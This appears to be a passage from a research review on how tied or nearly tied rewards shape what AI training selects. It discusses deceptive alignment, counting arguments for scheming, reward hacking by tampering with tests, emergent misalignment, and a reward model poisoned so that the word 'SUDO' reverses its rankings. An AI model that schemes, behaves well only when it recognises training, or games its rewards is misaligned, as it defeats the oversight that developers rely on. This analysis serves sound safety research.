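*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about honest answers. Its running example is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions such as whether the sun was shining. The developers cannot directly measure sunshine, so their feedback can depend only on what they can observe. Suppose their judgements about sunshine happen to be correct throughout training. Then a system that reports its own best guess earns full reward, and so does a system that predicts what the developers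 would conclude. The two give different answers only when the evidence would mislead the developers but not the system.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem shows that a dishonest agent can survive training, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that training is indifferent between agents that are equally capable under every change of circumstances. The theorem does not cover methods that inspect the network's internal workings or that happen to favour honest solutions.

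The exact tie also requires the deceptive assistant to imitate the honest one perfectly. Suppose it mistakes one training task in a thousand for real use and loses 1 point of reward each time. Its average reward is then 0.001 lower than the honest assistant's, a difference that training can act on. Extra reasoning can also reduce reward. Under a penalty of 0.0003 per token, like the one used for L1, spending ten more tokens on working out whether to behave would reduce reward by 0.003.

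### Fabricated reasoning and open cheating

Two other failures look similar but have a different relation to the reward.

| Failure | Behaviour in training, compared with honest work | Training reward, compared with honest work | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | The same | Equal | No reward computed from training behaviour |
| Fabricated reasoning with a correct answer | Different reasoning, same answer | Equal if only the answer counts | Any reward for sound reasoning, however small |
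| Open cheating on a flawed reward | Different | Higher | A change larger than the gap |

Fabricated reasoning that earns the same reward as honest reasoning is an ordinary example of the ties that binary rewards produce. There is no tie when open cheating earns more than honest work, as tampering with tests sometimes does.

Open cheating also affects whether honest policies belong to the tied set. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) compares motivations by how strongly training reinforces them through the behaviour they cause. In its example, developers reward a coding agent for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests earns less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests, so the motivation the developers intended is not optimal.

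Three other kinds of motivation can be optimal in Mallen and Shlegeris's model: pursuing reward for its own sake, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. These can tie with one another while the intended motivation scores lower than all of them. Honesty and deception tie only where the reward fully favours honest behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris add that training rarely reaches the optimum, so a slightly suboptimal motivation could still end up with a lot of influence.

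### The counting argument for scheming

One argument for expecting deception counts how many of the policies tied on reward are deceptive. Carlsmith illustrates it with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores it. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as valuing gold coins during the episode, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, since any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now, provided that performing well in training is a good way to gain power later. On this argument, there are more ways to be a high-scoring schemer than a high-scoring non-schemer, so training should be expected to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

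This is a claim about shares of the tied set, and turning it into a probability takes one more quantity. The odds of getting a schemer are

(number of schemers × average weight of a schemer) / (number of non-schemers × average weight of a non-schemer),

where a model's weight is the probability that training lands on it. The count settles the odds only if the average weights are about equal.

Carlsmith doubts that training is more likely to select schemer-like goals just because there are more of them. If someone prefers Mexican food, having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one tells us little about where they will eat. He also points out that selection can quickly overcome a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals. A preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 extra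 steps of selection would then cancel the imbalance, and large training runs have far more steps than that.

He therefore relies on a weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". Many different goals would lead to scheming, so without a good reason to think that training avoids it, scheming deserves substantial weight. He concedes that this argument is informal. Taking other considerations into account, he estimates a roughly 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than people would scheme, if it understands its own training and developers use standard methods.

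### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that has learned its training examples could give any answers to new ones, and almost all of these possibilities are wrong.

They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit the examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. Yet the trained network generalises, so training does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit.

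An experiment cited by Belrose and Pope shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The experimenters added a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

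Their deeper objection concerns the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides the possibilities. A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox.

 

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are picked uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked uniformly within the circle. Belrose and Pope think that the probability of a goal likewise depends on how goals are chosen, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

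### Replies to the objection

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others defend counting settings of the network's parameters instead of functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have the most. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A rule for addition that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain it. A table of memorised examples that takes up 500 bits leaves 500 free, so only 2⁵⁰⁰ programs contain it, even if each one answers new problems differently. Programs with the rule outnumber those with the table by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, so this count correctly predicts generalisation.

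Whether it also predicts scheming depends on which policies are simple. One commenter argues that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so its program needs no bits to specify helpfulness. Carlsmith accepts that this may make schemers somewhat simpler, but thinks the difference is probably small. Both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can leave out only the part that makes one of these concepts its goal. A schemer also has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, and he guesses that this adds more complexity than the simpler goal removes.

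The overfitting experiment shows that training is much more likely to produce some functions that fit the data than others. It doesn't show which of two policies training is more likely to produce when both do well on ordinary held-out tests. The new addition problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so a schemer would answer them correctly too.

A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* replies more broadly that friendly goals occupy a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure hardly matters. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from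 how training works. That seems about right, since the count shows that the tied set contains many deceptive policies, but their probability depends on how training selects from that set.

### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the policies behave differently. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. If going right earns nothing in 2% of episodes, its average reward is about 0.02 lower than that of coin-seeking, which breaks the tie.

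*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy (a goal that usually coincides with it) and those that do not. When its trained agents did badly on the distinguishing levels, they were still competently pursuing the proxy, even though no training reward was defined in terms of it, so they failed more because of their goals than because of their ability.

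Training on more situations is less reliable against a policy that behaves well whenever it recognises training. If the policy also recognises the added situations as training, it will behave well there and the tie will remain. Carlsmith therefore suggests adversarial training, which searches for situations where models fail, before the models understand how their training works. At that stage, a model has no reason to hide a schemer-like goal, and training penalises the goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward.

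Rewarding the reasoning process can also help, because training then scores the model's written reasoning as well as its other behaviour. A grader can penalise a deceptive model that writes down its real reasons, but the tie remains if the model's reasoning reads exactly like an honest model's.

The remaining influences come from training itself, without anyone writing them into the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that current models remain close to their starting behaviour in many respects, partly because training can't reinforce behaviour that a model never tries. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve honesty or dishonesty that the model acquired earlier. They also suggest that if a schemer only ever needs to pursue reward during training, it could lose its other motives through disuse and come to pursue reward for its own sake.

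A preference for simple solutions could favour either honest or deceptive policies, as the dispute over counting arguments shows. Belrose and Pope argue that it favours honesty, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, and a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Mallen and Shlegeris think simplicity may favour both schemers and reward-seekers, because a single general motive covers every context. They also think pressure for speed works against schemers, which must reason from a distant goal to the present task.

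### Experiments with known alternatives

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that contained several policies from the start, so that they could see which one training would favour. They labelled multiple-choice science questions "A" or "B" and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each character gives its name before answering.

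The model then underwent reinforcement learning on A questions alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It learned to answer as Alice essentially every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Its accuracy on B questions, which differed only in their label, fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. Accuracy on the held-out questions also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

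Alice and Bob don't tie, since only Alice earns reward on A questions. The result shows that when training selects a policy, it can also bring in that policy's behaviour outside training. A larger version had 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. After training on A, D and F, the one character that answered all three became dominant, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. But no character in either version answered every question, so the experiments don't show that training selects a deceptive policy when an honest one is available.

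A third version does contain a tie. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and created three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions then gave equal reward to the 2025 and 2026 characters, because both answer them. The 2025 character ended up with 81% of responses, compared with the 75% it would have had if the two had kept their relative proportions from the examples.

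This fits a theorem that Barzdukas and colleagues prove for an idealised mixture in which training adjusts only the weights of fixed policies. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, the ratio of a more common policy to a less common one keeps growing until the policies with lower rewards have disappeared. One experiment with a difference of six percentage points is weak support for the theorem, but it suggests that the starting model mattered more than how the policies would behave later. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 character to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because none of the characters answered them.

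### Preferences that training left open

In those experiments, the researchers chose the alternatives, but in other settings the alternatives have to arise through training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an agent whose goal is always the only red object in sight. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents learn in such cases. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on a second goal after the first. An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses, and each would have earned the same reward. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and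 recorded which one it reached first, over 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

These choices were far from arbitrary, even though training had not constrained them. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using the same formula that links reward-model scores to human preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also still preferred features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them, and reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably.

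These results count against assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the tied policies. The agents favoured whatever was easy for their networks to learn and whatever they had learned first, so the results don't show that training favours what designers intend. The agents were also small image-processing networks with no understanding of their training, so they couldn't have schemed.

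The evidence from language models is less controlled. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training examples alone don't determine whether the harmful behavior should stay narrow or spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of training data. None improved the model's general behavior without worsening its fit to the data.

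Mixing harmless examples into the training data should help, since it covers more of the situations where the two outcomes differ, but studies disagree about whether it does. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested two Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and traced much of the disagreement to the standard test for misalignment. Lengthening the test's prompts substantially changed how misaligned the models appeared.

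The policy that training selects may change later. Mallen (2026), in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, cautions that the model of selection he and Shlegeris proposed leaves out how AI systems might revise their motives by reflecting on them, or by influencing one another after release. Two systems that earned equal reward throughout training could then diverge, or a system that was honest at release could stop being honest, without a change to the reward.

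## Whether learned reward models score alternatives almost equally

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but the scores may be so close that the model's errors determine which response ranks higher. How often this happens depends on how evenly people are split between the responses and how reliably the model turns their judgements into scores.

### From preference splits to score differences

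Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to maximize the joint probability of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. The last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network extracts from the text. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting this layer amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

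Suppose a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B. If d is A's score minus B's and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the predicted probability of choosing A, the average log-likelihood of their choices is

p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope with respect to d is p − σ(d), so it peaks where σ(d) = p, which means

d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The fitted score difference is therefore the log-odds of preference. A 55/45 split gives ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

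With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds by e^(d/β), which here equals (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If β is 0.05, the multiplier is the preference odds raised to the 20th power, which is about 55 for odds of 55/45. A model that initially gave the two responses equally often would then give A about 55 times as often as B.

| Preference split | Score difference | Final odds, β = 0.1 | Final odds, β = 0.05 |
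|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |

A β of 0.05 is realistic. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used it in their reinforcement learning experiments for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. They repeated some runs at 0.0325, where a 55/45 split would give odds of about 480 to 1. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that developers don't rescale the scores first, though they often do.

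The split is also uncertain. If n annotators divide almost evenly, the standard error of the log-odds is about 2/√n, or 0.20 for 100 annotators. A 55/45 split among 100 people is therefore one standard error from an even split. Preference datasets usually contain only a few judgements of any one pair, so the network has to estimate small differences from comparisons of other pairs.

### Equally good answers

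RewardBench 2 includes a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, that each have many equally good answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so seven answers are correct. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the highest Ties score was 90.6 out of 100, and the model with the best overall average got 81.2. Scores varied more among the reward models they trained, and depended heavily on the training data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 on another and 87.6 on both combined.

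Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the correct answers nearly tie, because the test compares their spread only with the margin over incorrect answers. Suppose the seven colours score between 2.0 and 2.5 and the best wrong answer scores 1.0. The reward model passes both parts of the test, but at a β of 0.05, the 0.5 difference multiplies the odds of the highest-scoring colour over the lowest-scoring one by about 22,000. Some evaluations leave the set out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the evaluation format.

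Developers can also ask a language model to rate responses directly, which again produces exact ties. Malik and colleagues had language models rate each of four responses to a prompt from 1 to 10, and the models often gave several of them the same rating.

Human judgements can separate answers that are equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a liking for familiar and predictable text. They model the learned reward as

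true quality + α ln p₀(y) + noise,

where p₀(y) is the probability that a model without preference training gives to response y. To estimate α, they used a dataset in which people had rated both the correctness and the overall helpfulness of each response. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two large models supplied the probabilities, with an uncertainty of 0.07 in each case.

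However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, in which case part of the estimated bias is a reasonable preference.

If the bias is real, it breaks ties in true quality. Substituting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives a policy proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality/β).

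Among equally good answers, the second factor is constant, and the first exaggerates the starting model's differences in probability. Suppose one joke starts out twice as likely as another that is just as funny. With an exponent of 2, it becomes four times as likely. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 12.4, and it becomes about 5,400 times as likely.

That last figure is almost certainly too high because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the corresponding α is 0.0057, the exponent is about 1.11, and the ratio rises only from 2 to 2.2. But two responses of this length can differ in probability much more than the jokes do. If their average log-probabilities differ by 0.5 per token, the bias alone contributes 0.285 to the score difference and multiplies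 the odds favoring the more typical response by about 300. On this estimate, typicality bias would separate some equally good answers strongly and others barely at all.

Trained models sometimes settle on one of several equal options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts whose options should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the log-odds between options exceeded 14. With even starting odds and a β of 0.05, a score difference of 0.7 would produce log-odds of 14. But an optimiser can also narrow a policy when rewards are exactly equal, so we can't infer from the collapse how large the score differences were.

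### The spread of scores among likely responses

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far reward models separate the responses that a language model is likely to give. Its measure, reward variance, is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled for the same prompt. Reward variance is close to zero when most of the likely responses nearly tie.

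They trained five reward models to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Some were trained wholly or partly on comparisons between Pythia's own responses, and the remaining comparisons came from a public dataset. They used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward, and also made a compressed version of it that ranks responses in the same order but with smaller differences. The table gives results for three of the five reward models and both versions of the true reward, all normalised to a common scale. The typical difference is the square root of twice the variance.

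| Reward | Variance | Typical difference between two responses | Pairs of Pythia's responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from Pythia | 0.630 | 1.12 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half from Pythia | 0.555 | 1.05 | 64.0% |
| Learned, none from Pythia | 0.314 | 0.79 | 58.7% |
| Stand-in for the true reward | 0.256 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Compressed version of the true reward | 0.111 | 0.47 | 100% |

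Two random responses are usually not close by this measure. If the differences for the learned rewards were normally distributed, only about 4 to 5% of pairs would differ by less than 0.05. This figure is weak evidence about the gap between the two highest-scoring responses. The variances are also averages over prompts, so rewards could vary much less on some prompts than on others.

The accuracy figures suggest that scoring errors are often larger than the real differences between responses. The reward model trained without any of Pythia's responses misordered 41% of Pythia's pairs, compared with 24% of pairs from the public dataset. A benchmark built from other models' responses can therefore make a reward model look more reliable than it will be in training.

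A wide spread of scores does not show that a reward model is accurate either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models. One had the highest variance for every language model they tried, and it produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the gains did not carry over to the true reward.

Low variance also slows training. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. In the Pythia experiment, the compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but led to much slower improvement than the less accurate learned rewards. Across the rewards they tested, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after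 one pass through the data.

They also prove that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained, because the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The frequency of near-ties therefore depends on both models and can change as training makes different responses likely.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

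Researchers can measure how much scores vary through training alone by training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly identical. For the largest size, it was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

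They then had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses. For summaries and dialogue, at every size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time. In those cases, the differences between the two models were larger than the winner's lead, which makes the choice a near-tie by definition. The choice may not have mattered if both winners were good, but reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the winner significantly lower than the model that had picked it, which suggests that part of the lead was error.

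Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation model against one of the reward models and tracked how similarly the reward models ranked its outputs. The disagreement grew as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

Raw scores can exaggerate this kind of disagreement, because Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gap between two responses' scores. If one reward model gives an honest fix 5.3 and a tampered one 5.1, while another gives them 1.3 and 1.1, the models' scores for each fix differ by 4, but the gap is 0.2 in both. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen language model and differ only in their separately trained scoring layers. Their scores for the same response had variances from 3 to 14, including on safety prompts, so the standard deviations ranged from about 1.7 to 3.7, much larger than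 a difference of 0.20. Measuring the uncertainty of a gap requires the variance of the difference between two responses' scores, which these figures don't provide.

### Rewording that reverses a ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether small changes in wording can reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses, starting from pairs the model had ranked correctly. In the paraphrasing test, the experimenters found the five words or word fragments in each response that most affected the score difference and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. In a second test, they added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

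The table shows results for pairs from a dataset of human judgements about harmlessness. The flip rates are percentages of the initially correct rankings.

| Reward model | Initially correct | Flipped by paraphrasing | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
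| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The last model had been trained on corrupted data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its rankings. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of them. On questions that test truthfulness, paraphrasing flipped about 60 to 64% of the first three models' correct rankings, although these models ranked fewer than a third of the pairs correctly before paraphrasing.

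These are worst cases, because the experimenters searched for wording that would cause a flip. Some of the changes also affect more than wording. In one published example, a calm reply to someone who drinks to relax became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a reader might well like less. A reader could also reasonably take into account an explicit warning that an answer may be harmful.

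However, between 47% and 69% of correct rankings survived up to 15 rounds of rewriting aimed at the most sensitive words, so many score gaps were too large for this search to close. A flipped ranking can mean that the original gap was small or that the reward model reacted strongly to the new wording. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing the size of each gap before rewriting.

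Attempts to repair the rankings suggest that both explanations apply. The repairs use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One method uses these features to learn a correction to the score. On the harmlessness pairs, it restored 81% to 100% of the rankings that added phrases had flipped and left at least 87% of the unaltered pairs correctly ranked. For paraphrases, it restored 20% to 33% in three of the models and 65% in Beaver-7B. Another method suppresses the 200 features that the altered text activates most abnormally, and it restored 95% of the rankings reversed by "SUDO". A fixed phrase seems to trigger a large, consistent error that a learned correction can remove. Paraphrases produce more scattered changes, as one would expect if many of the flipped pairs had close scores before paraphrasing.

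### Why gaps may be small or large

Many requests have many good answers, so the top few scores can be close even if the average difference between responses is large. Small gaps can also come from disagreement among annotators. If 55% of annotators strongly prefer a blunt answer and 45% strongly prefer a gentle one, Bradley-Terry training gives the same reward difference, 0.20, as it would if every annotator were nearly indifferent. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy would give the majority's choice 55 times as often as the minority's, and almost half the annotators would rarely get the answer they wanted.

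Saturation can shrink the gaps between the best responses. Suppose a developer converts raw scores to a range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ. Raw scores of 0 and 1 become 0.50 and 0.73, but raw scores of 5 and 6 become 0.993 and 0.998. Both pairs differ by 1 before conversion, but afterward the gap between the higher two is about 55 times smaller.

Developers may also bring a reward close to a tie by adjusting it. In the earlier example of a coding agent that makes unrequested changes, the best policy switches when the penalty weight passes 0.5. A developer who raises the weight in steps of 0.1 and stops as soon as the problem improves will settle on 0.6, where the better policy leads by only 0.04. Developers have a reason to stop early if a larger penalty would make the agent complete fewer tasks, but how often they do so is unknown.

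Systematic biases can produce large gaps, even between responses that deserve equal scores. If a reward model adds 0.002 for every token, an extra 300 tokens raise the score by 0.6, three times the difference from a 55/45 split. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisation models became too wordy when trained for overall quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy. Combining several reward models didn't solve this, because they all made similar errors. Malik and colleagues compared responses from eight language models and found that reward models tended to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models did.

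The training data can also exaggerate differences. If annotators judge a pair only once, the likelihood of that judgement keeps rising as the score difference grows in favour of the preferred alternative, even if the annotator was nearly indifferent. Only other comparisons, regularisation or the end of training limit the difference.

### Gaps between safe and unsafe responses

The most relevant gap for explaining harmful behaviour is the difference in reward between the best safe response and the best unsafe one. None of these studies reports how such gaps are distributed. They mostly report accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. A reward model that scores every safe response 0.01 above the unsafe one has the same accuracy as a model that scores it 5 above.

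Accuracy varies widely between test sets. On the Safety prompts in RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored the correct response highest of four 96.7% of the time. On the harmlessness pairs used to test rewording, it agreed with the human choice only 61.9% of the time. Noisy human labels may explain part of the difference. RewardBench 2 also uses clearer contrasts, with one refusal against three responses that comply with a harmful request, and its designers checked every example by hand. Large score gaps on such prompts would not show that the gaps are large between the responses a model gives in training.

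The first *RewardBench* (2024) plots the scores of preferred and rejected responses as two distributions, but these don't determine the score gap within each pair. If two preferred responses score 1 and 3 and two rejected ones score 0 and 2, the gaps could be 1 and 1 or 3 and −1, depending on how the responses are paired. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* plots score differences within pairs, but only for the poisoned model and only for pairs whose ranking the experimenters had already reversed.

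To measure the gap directly, researchers could sample many responses to each request from the model in training, have people label them safe or unsafe, and subtract the best unsafe score from the best safe score. Repeating this with reward models trained from different seeds would show how much each gap varies. If the gap for a request averaged 3 and varied by 0.3, retraining the reward model would almost never put an unsafe response first. If it averaged 0.2 with the same variation, an unsafe response would come first about a quarter of the time.

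## What training does at a tie and near one

Most of the results so far concern optimal policies, but a trained model has whatever policy the algorithm has reached when its developers stop training. Training may shift probability from one behaviour to another even when both earn equal reward, and it may take a long time to favour the one with higher reward when the difference is slight.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

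*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses how GRPO behaves when a checker makes random mistakes. Suppose a model answers one question many times, and p is its probability of a wrong answer. J is the share of right answers that the checker accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, so J is also the expected reward for a right answer minus the expected reward for a wrong one. The two rewards tie exactly when J is 0.

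For small updates, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the current p. J/σ is the average difference between right and wrong answers after GRPO has normalised the rewards. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the model learns from its own samples, which offer little contrast when nearly all of them are right or nearly all wrong. The other appears because probabilities near 0 or 1 respond less to a given change in the model's internal scores.

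A checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. If the model is wrong half the time, p falls at a rate of 0.063η. A checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones has a J of −0.05, and p rises at 0.007η, about a ninth as fast. With unlimited training, the model ends up always right under the first checker and always wrong under the second. Under a perfect checker, the model also ends up always right, but p initially falls twice as fast as under the first, at 0.125η. As long as J is positive, random mistakes slow learning without changing where it ends.

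The threshold at J = 0 is knife-edge, because a checker that accepts 70% of right answers is on it only if it accepts exactly 70% of wrong ones. A checker on either side stays there under small enough changes. The one with a J of −0.05, for example, stays misleading if each of its two rates changes by less than 0.025. Training can therefore make a model worse without a tie, and a developer has to cross one only when repairing such a checker until J is positive.

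Over a limited amount of training, even crossing the threshold has a gradual effect. Suppose false positives and false negatives are equally common. In the time a perfect checker takes to cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, a checker with J = 0.05 cuts it to about 47%, and one with J = −0.05 raises it to about 53%. The effect becomes a jump only as training time grows without limit.

### The coding experiment

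Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against a test suite and then flipped the verdicts at random to produce checkers with different values of J. They did five runs per checker, each lasting 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
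|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of every result fits the equation, but the collapse at −0.1 is much larger than expected from it. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about −0.2 for the misleading checker and 3 for the perfect one, yet the model lost nearly all of its 12.8 points with the misleading checker and gained only 8 with the perfect one. Rad and colleagues point to a possible cause. Their software gives zero reward to responses that exceed the length limit, so if a deteriorating model writes longer responses, the effective J falls further. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy checkers would eventually catch up.

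At J = 0.3, rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' equation fits this finding early in training. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, J/σ is 1.56 for a checker that errs only by rejecting correct programs and 0.68 for one that errs only by accepting wrong ones. Groups of eight responses shrink the first checker's advantage but don't reverse it. Rad and colleagues connect the finding to their result for late training, but that result implies the opposite, since errors die out faster when the checker never rejects a correct answer.

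### How far J can predict the outcome

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. J is usually well above zero at the error rates it collects. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker had a J of about 0.50. J can fall as models improve. One checker that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a stronger one.

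J can be negative for individual questions even when its average is positive. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer, so J can't be positive for that question. The equation treats each question separately, but a real model carries what it learns from one question over to others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, experimenters reversed every verdict on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct verdicts, so the effect of the correctly graded majority evidently outweighed that of the rest. When they reversed the verdicts on half of the questions, which makes the average J zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the average J is 0.4, so a positive average doesn't guarantee improvement in every model.

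### Winner-take-all among correct answers

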